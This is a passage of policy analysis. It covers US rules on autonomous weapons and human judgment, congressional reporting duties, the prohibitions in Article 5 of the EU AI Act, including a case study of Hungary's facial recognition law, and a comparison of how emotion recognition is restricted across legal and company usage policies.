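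The brigade has to settle this question before the drones arrive. The 2012 edition required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost contact, be unable to attack any target an operator had not selected. A designer who reads that strictly will build drones that abandon the attack when the formation breaks apart. Such drones would be much less useful, because tanks under threat usually scatter, so arms makers and commanders have a reason to prefer the looser reading. Just Security adds that if a drone then struck unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

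The Harpy, a drone Israel has had since the early 1990s, detects the signals of enemy radars and destroys their source. An operator decides where to send it but not which radar it hits, so it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, although it is far simpler than a modern image recogniser. An American equivalent would need both approvals. Its operators might reply that "the three air-defence radars around this airfield" is a specific target group. They would have a point if good intelligence showed that those were the only radars there. The same drone would then be semi-autonomous on that mission and autonomous the next day over unfamiliar ground.

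Anduril, an American arms company, has described its Altius 600 and 700 drones in ways that fit two different categories in the directive. The drones run on the company's Lattice software and can recognise and track targets and hunt together in swarms. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on every attack, which would make them semi-autonomous. Just Security concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on whether the military chooses to let it act alone.

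The Directive only partly supports that conclusion. It defines an autonomous weapon by what the weapon "can" do, which covers a drone that would attack by itself if somebody changed a setting. In the 2012 edition, however, the duty to seek approval depended on how the military intended to use a weapon, so an Altius whose operator approved every strike would not have needed senior review. The 2023 edition is stricter, because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon has no mode designed to work autonomously. The classification therefore depends on whether the drones delivered to the military lack the autonomous mode altogether or have one that operators are ordered not to switch on, and marketing material does not reveal this.

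The definitions fit worst for software that recommends targets but is not part of any weapon. Scale AI, which supplies the military, uses "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and test multi-step actions and propose courses of action to a commander. Just Security finds it unclear where such systems belong. They most likely fall outside the Directive, which governs weapon systems. If software proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it and a pilot drops a guided bomb on it, a person has selected the target and the bomb is semi-autonomous at most.

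This is already happening on a large scale. NOTUS relays reports that Claude, whose maker Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons, helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers were presumably working at once, so the average doesn't show how long any of them spent on a target. As with the immigration official who approves 200 recommendations in a day, the doubt is whether a person properly considered each one. Early in the war, American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. It isn't clear that AI had any part in choosing the school, but an officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated record that produced it will not catch the mistake.

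### Why the standard is vague

The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" without a formal definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Missiles may approach a ship seconds apart, too quickly for a sailor to approve each shot from the ship's gun. An officer instead exercises judgment earlier, by checking for nearby airliners and deciding whether to switch the gun on and with what settings. A drone searching a town for one vehicle leaves time for somebody to look at a picture before it strikes. A single rule on approving shots would therefore be too strict for the gun or too permissive for the drone.

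Basumallik and colleagues quote Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" the military will use the weapon, rather than manual control. A person might therefore meet the standard by studying the area, deciding to launch the weapon, and letting it operate autonomously afterward.

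Critics can fairly object that nobody can check compliance with an undefined level of judgment, since any amount can be called appropriate afterwards. Testers cannot measure, for example, how much a commander should know before launching a boat that will choose its own targets for the next three days. They can test other parts of the Directive, such as whether a weapon breaks off an attack that takes too long. They can also check whether trained operators understand the display and whether the procedure for switching a function off is clear, as the 2012 edition required.

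New weapons are few and differ greatly from one another, which on Kaplow's account favours a standard over a rule. But a vague standard normally becomes clearer as judges apply it and publish their reasons. The Pentagon's reviewers do not publish theirs, so an arms company, a legislator or an allied government cannot learn from earlier decisions what "appropriate" has come to mean. The secrecy seems to me a bigger weakness than the wording, and a better definition would not remove it.

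### What Congress requires

Congress has so far mostly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. It does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which is one of the few that it passes every year. Basumallik and colleagues trace three duties that build on one another:

| Defence act for | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any change to the Directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
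| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026 | Each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon it covers and how long it should last | Within 30 days |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. None of the three duties gives Congress a veto. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send a new notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, so a temporary exception could continue for years with little scrutiny. The reports on approvals also leave out semi-autonomous weapons, so the initial decision about whether a weapon is semi-autonomous matters even more.

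The bill for 2027 would go further. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write the Directive's review process into law and set out what human judgment requires. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a weapon would have to allow human supervision, give its controllers adequate data, include ways to intervene and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses.

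NOTUS reports that the Senate text still doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. That is largely right, because most of the list describes the machine rather than the person supervising it. The Navy's patrol boat could have a stop button, manual controls and excellent records, and still share its one supervisor with 40 other boats. The records are probably the most valuable item on the list, because they would let an investigator reconstruct why the boat fired.

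Under a strict reading, the supervision requirement could also rule out weapons that work beyond radio contact, which would bring the bill closer to a ban than the Directive has ever been. The committee probably did not mean that, since it urges the Pentagon in the same text to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the Directive's waiver would remain in force, because the bill does not mention it.

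The one real prohibition in the Senate text would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It is narrower than the nuclear clause of the 2024 Framework, which also covered steps that inform the President's decision, but a later president could not cancel the Senate prohibition with a memorandum. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

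None of this is law yet. On 14 July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up its bill, short of the 60 votes needed (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democratic opposition in both chambers to the war in Iran, and notes that the House also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill. The rules on autonomous weapons did not cause the delay; Republicans on the Senate committee had accepted a text that largely followed a Democratic proposal.

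In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with the committee's draft because the full Senate had not yet passed a bill. As of 5 December, there is no public sign of a Senate vote or an agreed text. If Congress does not finish before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and the next Congress has to start again.

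### The overdue rewrite

Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review the policy every year after that. The update is meant to account for rapidly changing AI capabilities and to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command". Three months after the deadline, no new edition has appeared.

The Pentagon seems more likely to have missed the deadline than to have finished a new edition without releasing it, because it published both earlier editions and arms companies need to know which designs will require approval. An unreleased edition is still possible. The 2024 defence act would require the Pentagon to brief the committees on the changes, but that briefing need not be public. The 2023 edition applies until a new one takes effect.

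Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over the summer to ask what the department was considering, and told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition, is less worried about the rewrite because he thinks the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect careful testing but a weaker one to expect careful human judgment, since a weapon can reliably hit what its software selects even when the software selects the wrong target. A strategy memo Hegseth issued in January includes the line "speed wins", which also suggests that the department will not want a slower review.

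The number of weapons to review will probably grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters by 1 October 2027. The milestones Vincent reports include nominating a commander by 7 January and consulting Congress on new purchasing powers by the end of December, but not revising the Directive. If the new command buys autonomous weapons as quickly as it hopes, the same few officials will have to approve each new type twice, or the Deputy Secretary will have to sign many waivers.

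## Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act binds companies, police forces and other public bodies but exempts military and national security uses, whereas the 2024 Framework bound only America's national security agencies. Article 5's eight original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Legislators later added two more on sexual deepfakes, which take effect on 2 December 2026.

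| Point | Banned practice | Conditions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating people | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the aim or effect is to distort behaviour; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | None listed |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerable people | The vulnerability comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation; same aim or effect and same harm as in (a) | None listed |
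| (c) | Social scoring | The score reflects behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time; it leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None listed |
| (d) | Predicting crime | The system assesses an individual's risk of committing a criminal offence, "solely" from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
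| (e) | Scraping faces | Untargeted; from the internet or surveillance cameras; to create or expand a facial recognition database | None listed |
| (f) | Inferring emotions | At work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Sorting people by biometric data | Individually; to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
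| (h) | Live remote biometric identification | In real time; in a publicly accessible place; for law enforcement | Three kinds of search, each with prior authorisation |

Article 5 bans a practice only if it meets every condition listed for it. Points (a) to (g) forbid anyone to market, supply or use the systems they describe. Point (h) forbids only the use, so a company can sell live face recognition to a police force that cannot lawfully use it.

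Points (a) and (b) cover effects as well as aims, whereas every prohibition in the Framework depended on intent. A company whose chatbot persuades confused elderly users to empty their savings could violate point (b) without intending to. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in proportionate safeguards against foreseeable manipulation before release.

Most of the practices banned by Article 5 cannot be made lawful by any assessment, paperwork or consent. *Chapter II*, a page on an unofficial AI Act website, describes the article as having no such "compliance route", but point (h) works more like a duty to obtain approval.

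### One case, two verdicts

Suppose a city's police use software to score every adult resident for the risk of committing burglary, based on age, address, debts, number of children and type of car. Point (d) bans this, because the software is an AI system that predicts whether individuals will commit a criminal offence and relies solely on profiling. The exception doesn't apply, because no fact links any of these residents to a burglary.

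Suppose detectives run the same software on only two residents, whom a witness saw carrying goods out of a burgled house, to help judge whether the two were involved. The exception applies because the detectives' suspicion already rests on a verifiable fact about a crime. The software is then a high-risk system, which the AI Act allows subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight.

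The ban also doesn't cover police scoring streets instead of people to decide where to send patrols. But if they then used a street's score to rate the people living there, they would be profiling individuals, and the ban could apply. Predicting minor administrative offences is outside the ban too, but a government can't avoid the ban by relabelling a crime as administrative, because "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law.

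The word "solely" created an easy loophole in the Framework. For Article 5, the European Commission tries to close it by requiring any additional element in a crime prediction to be "real, substantial and meaningful". A police force could not add irrelevant data, such as residents' shoe sizes, to the burglary score and claim that it no longer relied solely on profiling.

The Commission is more permissive in another example, where it says the ban does not apply to a judge who consults a risk tool when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, even though the tool uses age group, income and employment status. The accusation is presumably the objective fact that supports the judge's assessment. But the accusation concerns a crime the defendant may already have committed, while the tool helps predict a future one, partly from the kind of characteristics that the ban was meant to keep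 from deciding such questions alone. The example is defensible only if the judge has other solid grounds and gives the score limited weight.

### How the Commission interprets the list

The Commission published its guidelines two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines do not bind courts or regulators, and the Commission calls its examples only indicative, but it asks national authorities to draw on the guidelines so that similar systems are treated alike across the EU. Latvia's central bank points out that they do not cover the deepfake bans.

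Many of the examples come in pairs that differ in one respect:

| Banned, in the Commission's view | Not banned under Article 5 | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer uses unrelated bank data on customers' spending to price life insurance | A car insurer proportionately raises the premium of a driver whose device records speeding | Whether the data has to do with the risk |
| Software infers people's religion from their faces or tattoos | Software sorts people by whether they wear a cross or a scarf | Clothes and accessories are not biometric data |
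| A company harvests every face it can find on social media | A search engine looks for matches to one uploaded photograph | Whether the search has a particular target |
| A shopping centre runs live face recognition to find shoplifters for the police | The shopping centre does so on its own behalf | Whether the purpose is law enforcement |

The second pair shows how a technical definition can defeat a ban's purpose. A scarf may reveal a woman's religion more reliably than her face does, and software that singles her out by her scarf can do her the same harm. Point (g) is still stricter than the Framework's clause on biometric inference because it doesn't contain the word "solely", so software that used a surname as well as a photograph would not obviously fall outside the European ban.

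Despite its general advice to read the bans narrowly, the European Commission reads the ban on social scoring broadly. Selection for an extra fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, even if the inspectors find nothing and the person suffers no harm. Rewarding some people can count as treating everyone else worse. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, or when an official weighs the score alongside other facts, provided the score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. Under this reading, an agency could not avoid the ban just by having an official sign off on every score, although that might be enough to avoid the Framework's rule on immigration decisions.

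One of the Commission's examples closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In it, a tax authority scores parents for fraud risk using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops their benefits and demands repayment, which drives many families into severe hardship. In another, a city cuts benefits for residents it rates as untrustworthy, partly for returning library books late or doing too little volunteering.

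The Commission then narrows the ban by excluding evaluations, such as credit checks based on income and debts, that serve a specific, legitimate purpose and comply with other laws. This makes the ban partly circular, since an authority must decide whether a score is justified and lawful before it can tell whether Article 5 forbids it. But the Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and deployer. If inspectors ask why a welfare agency's model uses claimants' internet connections, the agency must show that the information is relevant.

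### Untargeted face scraping

The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can. Its main example is a company that collects faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, along with details such as location and sometimes the person's name, and lets customers search them by uploading a photograph. The company in this example closely resembles Clearview AI, an American company that built its search engine this way.

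The ban still applies if a company scrapes one group of people at a time but ends up with much the same database, skips websites that have opted out of scraping, or also uses the database for something else. People who post a photograph of themselves on social media have not agreed to be included in a facial recognition database by doing so.

The ban doesn't cover scraping without AI, collecting voices, or gathering faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. It also leaves out databases that companies completed before February 2025 and no longer expand by scraping. But the European Commission says that nobody has a legal basis under EU data protection law for building such a database. A victim may do better to complain under that law, which covers both old and new images.

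### Live identification by police

Point (h) has the most detailed exceptions. Police may use live identification where strictly necessary to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; or to find suspects in serious crimes. These crimes must be on the AI Act's list, which includes murder, rape and drug trafficking but not ordinary burglary, and must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

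Police searching a city for a kidnapped child can use live face recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it for that purpose. Without such a law, the ban still applies. The police must also have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in a non-public section of an EU database.

A judge or an independent administrative authority must then approve this particular search, including its area and duration. A prosecutor supervising the investigation is not independent enough. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They also can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position solely because the system reported a match.

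These rules exclude general searches for wanted people. In one of the Commission's examples, a police van outside a football stadium scans the crowd for everyone on a watchlist of suspects, people of intelligence interest and vulnerable people. This use is illegal, even though some people on the watchlist may be wanted for crimes listed in the Act, because the police have no information that any particular person will attend. If they had a photograph of a wanted drug trafficker and reason to expect him at the match, they could seek approval to look for him.

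Police can install cameras capable of face recognition long before any approval. The European Commission accepts such cameras outside places of worship, doctors' offices and bars, as long as police don't use them for indiscriminate identification. Passers-by cannot tell whether face recognition is on. Coverage also varies between countries, because special arrangements let Ireland and Denmark opt out of some of the rules on policing.

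### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed amendments that soon tested point (h). They effectively banned Budapest Pride and other LGBTQ demonstrations, and made attending one an infraction, a petty offence punishable by a fine. They also allowed facial recognition in investigations of all infractions, including jaywalking, where the law had previously allowed it only for those punishable by detention. The government justified the restrictions on assemblies as child protection, according to *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*, a briefing by the law firm CMS.

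EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, explains how the identification works in its *Legal analysis*. The police send a still image to a system run by the national forensic institute. The software compares the face with a register built from identity cards, passports and driving licences and returns the five closest matches. The police then decide which of them may be the suspect. The institute's standard procedure requires two experts to agree independently on a match, but this step can be skipped in infraction cases.

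One of the two disputed conditions of point (h) is that identification happens in real time. A defender of the law could argue that it does not, because the software analyses still images one by one after officers have recorded them. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality would depend on whether the police identified people live or after the event.

EDRi replies that the police can connect directly to the system during a march, so they could film someone and learn their name soon afterwards. The Commission's guidelines support this argument. They treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the scene, and they warn that even a photograph taken covertly on a phone and submitted for an immediate search may break the ban. So analysing still images is no defence if the marcher is still in the street. But EDRi had inferred from the legislation that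 officers could connect on the spot, and had asked the police to confirm it.

EDRi also argues that the Hungarian law itself violates Article 5, because it doesn't rule out live identification and because it deters people from protesting, one of the dangers point (h) was meant to prevent. This argument is less convincing, because point (h) bans a particular use of AI, and the law permits identification a week later as well as on the spot. A marcher who expects a fine in the post may be just as afraid to attend, yet the AI Act deliberately allows later identification as a high-risk use. The Act's distinction between live and later identification would disappear if deterrence were enough to violate Article 5.

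The other dispute is whether pursuing an infraction counts as law enforcement, which the AI Act defines in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security. On a literal reading, a petty offence is not a crime, so the ban doesn't apply. In Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, three civil liberties groups reject the idea that Hungary can escape EU law by calling an offence an infraction.

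They have the better argument, because European courts consider the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as how national law classifies it, and these fines are meant to punish. EDRi adds that Hungarian data protection law treats the handling of infractions as law enforcement, but the provision it quotes lists infractions separately from criminal offences, which slightly weakens the point. In any case, organising a banned assembly is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and a camera used to search for the organiser also scans everyone nearby.

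If both conditions are met, no exception applies. Attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes, and the one-year prison term for organising one is below the four-year threshold. Live identification of people at a banned Pride march would therefore almost certainly violate Article 5, while identification some days later probably would not.

Identifying people after the event may still be illegal under human rights law. The European Commission gives the example of police using street cameras and social media photographs to trace the organiser of a protest held without notifying the authorities. Article 5 does not ban this, but the Commission doubts that it is strictly necessary. It cites a similar case, *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found both live and retrospective face recognition disproportionate.

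The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) reported in November that the authorities had banned events they considered LGBTQ-related and opened criminal investigations into some organisers. Hungary has since changed government, and in October 2026 its parliament removed restrictions on LGBTQ "propaganda" from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). This may weaken the assembly ban, which relied on that law. The power to use facial recognition for every infraction comes from separate acts, so amending the child protection law would not remove it. Bayer (2026), in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn*, reports that human rights advocates welcomed the vote but still saw crucial gaps.

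### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to systems that people market, supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose rather than who operates the system. The Act therefore exempts a system that a private contractor uses to gather intelligence for a spy agency, but covers one that a soldier uses to help the police find suspects.

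Suppose a company develops a live face recognition system and sells it to both the army and the police. Because the system is partly for law enforcement, the company has to make the whole system meet the Act's requirements. Article 5 does not apply when the army uses it for defence, but point (h) binds the police. If the company had made the system only for the army, and the army later lent it to the police for a football match, the police would have to make sure it complied with the Act before using it.

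Terrorism is the hardest area to classify because preventing an attack is both police work and a matter of national security. The same search for a bomber at a railway station might need a judge's approval if the police ran it, but fall outside the Act if an intelligence service did. A government could therefore be tempted to give such work to its intelligence service.

The EU's Court of Justice does not let a government escape EU law merely by invoking national security, which it defines as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. Hungary would have struggled to present fines for attending Pride as a matter of national security, but cases in which people are identified secretly would rarely reach a court.

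The Act also does not cover research done before a system reaches the market, and it places no duties on people who use AI purely for personal purposes. Neither exclusion protects a company that sells a banned system. Article 5 also applies to free and open-source software, which the Act otherwise treats leniently.

### Who enforces the bans

By 2 August 2025, each EU country had to designate market surveillance authorities, which are regulators with powers modelled on product safety law. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, including a campaign group that the AI system has not affected. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other EU countries, and the Commission can decide whether Article 5 bans the system.

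Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For EU institutions, the maximum is €1.5 million.

Enforcement is weakest against national public bodies. Each country decides whether regulators can fine its own authorities and how heavily, although several of the bans are aimed mainly at police forces and welfare agencies. A government that wanted its police to identify protesters would be unlikely to let regulators fine them heavily. In a case like Hungary's, pressure would have to come from the courts or from the Commission, which can bring proceedings against a member state that breaks EU law.

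The European Commission considers that the bans have direct effect, so people can also rely on them before a national court and ask for an urgent order to stop a banned practice. To do this, they need to know that the system exists. This route was open even in the first six months, before the provisions on regulators and fines applied. The US Framework gave nobody a comparable right.

The number of fines is a poor measure of whether the bans work. A low number could mean that companies have withdrawn banned products or never launched them, which is what the legislators wanted. It could also mean that regulators lack staff or technical expertise, that victims don't know a system has scored them, or that the narrow wording lets most practices through.

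Another possibility is that older laws already stop many of the practices Article 5 prohibits. Before the AI Act, a French court had ruled against a face recognition project, and the Dutch and French data protection authorities had issued warnings to a supermarket and a football club over the same technology. Dutch judges had also struck down a government system for detecting welfare fraud. If similar cases continue under data protection law, an illegal system may go out of use without an Article 5 fine. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many complaints regulators receive, why they reject them, and which products companies withdraw after an inquiry.

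## Emotion recognition under several lists

Emotion recognition software uses data about people, usually their faces, voices or movements, to estimate what they feel. A shop can use it to study customers, a school to monitor pupils' attention, and a police force to screen crowds or detect lies. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* all restrict it, as did the 2024 Framework until it was rescinded. The four clauses are similar, but small differences in wording determine whether someone may use a particular tool.

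| List | What it forbids | Where | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Framework | To "detect, measure, or infer an individual's emotional state" from data about that person | Anywhere, if the AI is part of a national security system | "a lawful and justified reason" |
| Article 5(1)(f) | To market, supply or use AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" | "workplace and education institutions" | "medical or safety reasons" |
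| OpenAI | "inference regarding an individual's emotions" | "the workplace and educational settings" | "when necessary for medical or safety reasons" |
| Anthropic | To "build or support" systems or techniques for inferring emotions | Anywhere | "medical or safety reasons", and analysis that people have agreed to |

The Framework's clause covered the most people and the most kinds of data, but had the loosest exception. Its one example of a justified reason was supporting the health of government staff who consent, and the words "such as" left agencies free to propose others. NSPM-11, the White House's replacement, does not mention emotion recognition, so an agency that wants to score voices for emotion today mainly has to consider the memorandum's surveillance ban.

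OpenAI's clause closely follows the EU's but applies to customers everywhere. Anthropic's clause is not limited to work and education. It covers building emotion detectors as well as using them, so a customer who had Claude write the code for one would violate the clause even if the finished detector ran without Claude. But a paragraph at the end of the same section permits analysis that people have consented to. Gizmodo quoted an earlier version of the policy that addressed consent more directly, barring customers from tracking a person's "emotional state" without their consent.

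### Six systems, four lists

In the table below, the verdicts in the Framework column apply if a security agency ran the system before June 2026. Those in the Article 5 column follow the European Commission's guidelines, and those in each company's column apply if the tool runs on that company's model. "Disputed" means that the wording supports more than one answer or that authorities seem to disagree.

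| System | 2024 Framework | Article 5(1)(f) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call centre scores its staff's voices for anger | Disputed: banned unless the agency has a good enough reason | Banned: a voice is biometric data, and the staff are at work | Banned: the staff are at work | Disputed: banned, unless a signed consent form counts as agreement |
| The same tool scores customers | Disputed: the same test as for staff | Allowed, as a high-risk use: customers are not at work | Disputed: the tool is in a workplace but the caller isn't | Disputed: banned, unless staying on the line counts as agreement |
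| A camera detects a driver's fatigue | Allowed: fatigue is not an emotion, and safety is a good reason | Allowed: fatigue is a physical state | Allowed, for the same reason | Allowed by the emotion clause, though a separate clause on tracking may require the driver's consent |
| Software reads employees' messages for stress | Disputed: text counts as data, so the reason decides | Disputed: the Commission leaves text out, but an Italian regulator has invoked the AI Act | Banned: the clause covers any kind of data | Disputed: banned, unless staff have agreed |
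| An exam camera follows students' eyes | Allowed, if it does not infer anxiety | Allowed, on the same condition | Allowed, on the same condition | Allowed by the emotion clause, on the same condition |
| A lie detector questions travellers at a border | Disputed: lying may not be an emotional state, and border security may be a good reason | Allowed by this point, as a high-risk use: travellers are not at work or school | Disputed: the emotion clause doesn't apply, but others may | Disputed: it depends on how the detector works and what "safety" means |

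Only the fatigue monitor and the exam camera get much the same answer everywhere.

Other clauses can change whether a use is allowed. OpenAI also forbids the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on biometric data, which could cover customer scoring and the lie detector. Read literally, it would also cover the fatigue monitor, which classifies drivers as tired or alert from their faces, though OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant to ban a safety device that its emotion clause allows. A border agency would also need OpenAI's approval for any law enforcement or national security use. Anthropic bars its models from making or suggesting law enforcement decisions, but may negotiate different terms with government customers.

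### Biometric data or text

The European Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as applying only to systems that use biometric data, although the article does not contain the word "biometric". It takes that condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban and the Act's other rules on the technology cover the same things. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but not software that infers it from what the employee writes.

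This is an odd place to draw the line if the aim is to protect workers. A message to a colleague that begins "I can't take much more of this" reveals more than typing speed does, and the employer has the same power over the person who wrote it. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis, determining the tone of an article, is also mild. A court could accept that example and still decide that monitoring employees' private messages for distress is prohibited, because nothing in the wording of point (f) rules that out.

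The condition could also become much narrower. Under EU data protection law, data counts as biometric only if it allows someone to identify a person uniquely, but the AI Act's definition leaves that requirement out. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the Act's preamble nonetheless says to interpret the term in the light of data protection law. If courts adopted the stricter definition, a call centre tool that scored voices without being able to identify the speakers might escape the ban. The Commission prefers the broader definition, which fits the ban's purpose better because a supervisor who receives a score usually knows who was on the phone.

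OpenAI avoids the argument by not specifying a type of data. Its guide for European customers also omits the biometric condition when paraphrasing Article 5, so a customer who follows OpenAI's rules will comply with the ban whether or not it is limited to biometric data.

### Emotions and physical states

The preamble to the AI Act lists happiness, anger and shame among the emotions, and classes pain and fatigue as physical states. Merely detecting an obvious expression does not count as emotion recognition either. A broadcaster may therefore use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but not to conclude that one of them is unhappy. A manager who sees only the counts could still draw that conclusion, and it is doubtful whether the ban applies when a person, not the software, makes the inference.

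The boundary is hard to draw because the same sign, such as drooping eyelids, may mean that a lorry driver is falling asleep or that a student is bored. The Commission treats boredom and lack of interest as emotional. A supplier could sell one camera for both purposes and change only the label on the screen. The Future of Privacy Forum also says the Act doesn't specify whether a mood is an emotion.

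The ban may also leave a gap for software that infers intentions, such as an employer's tool that watches video calls for signs that someone is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts this, because the Act's general definition mentions intentions but point (f) mentions only emotions. The Commission's reading makes the ban harder to evade, but to adopt it, a court would have to add a word that the legislators used in the definition and left out of point (f).

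Under both the Framework and Anthropic's policy, the question is whether the lie detector infers an emotion. It does if it detects lies by measuring nervousness, but not if it compares a traveller's answers with other records.

### Employees and customers

The AI Act limits its ban on emotion recognition to work and education because employers and schools have so much power over the people they monitor. The Commission reads both settings broadly, counting job interviews, volunteering and self-employment as work. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the ban as applying from recruitment to dismissal. A language app that reads its users' emotions is lawful if they choose to use it but unlawful if their college requires it.

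A call centre may therefore measure a customer's anger, for instance to help staff deal with difficult calls, but not the employee's, so the supplier has to separate the two voices. The Commission is more lenient about people who are only in the background, such as stewards at a football stadium where cameras look for aggressive spectators. Software that also reads the stewards' faces is outside the ban if they are not its target, though the operator must try to avoid screening them and make sure that any screening doesn't harm them.

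The Commission also allows a call centre to use emotion recognition on its own staff for personal training, as long as human resources never sees the results and they can't affect anyone's job. This is sensible, but Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so an employer who uses the training exception is relying on guidelines that don't bind a court.

The lists also treat consent differently. Employees cannot waive the EU ban by signing a form, but Anthropic's policy permits analysis that people have agreed to. Its examples are fraud checks on a bank account and consumer apps whose users have opted in, which people can usually refuse without losing much. An employee who receives a consent form with a contract is less free to refuse, and the policy would be clearer if it specified whether signing that form counts as consent. If it does, anyone who uses the scores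 to evaluate workers must still have a qualified person review them and must tell the workers that AI was involved.

### Safety and productivity

An employer who wants to know whether staff are stressed can nearly always say the aim is to look after them, so the Commission reads the exception narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't qualify. The employer must have a specific need and no less intrusive way to meet it, and can't reuse the data to judge performance. Measuring boredom is illegal in an ordinary office, for example, but may be lawful for someone handling dangerous chemicals.

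The narrow medical exception covers certified medical devices used in therapy and tools that help employees or students with autism. It doesn't cover software that screens a workforce for burnout or depression, even though depression is an illness and the Commission says that detecting whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. This is probably because the results would go to an employer instead of a doctor, but the guidelines would be more convincing if they included this explanation. National laws can be stricter and forbid all medical uses at work.

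OpenAI and Anthropic use the same phrase without defining it. A bank that scanned its tellers' faces for signs of collusion in a robbery could call that a safety measure under either policy, and OpenAI or Anthropic would decide whether to agree. OpenAI would have a slightly better basis for refusing because its policy includes the word "necessary".

### Whether the science supports a ban

The preamble to the AI Act also gives a scientific reason for the ban, citing the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition. A scowl would be a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowled, and a specific one if people who were not angry seldom did. It would generalise if both held across cultures and situations.

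*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, is the main review of the evidence, and the Commission cites it. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary so much between cultures, situations and individuals that a face alone is poor evidence of an emotion. A scowl can also accompany different emotions, or none, as when someone is concentrating.

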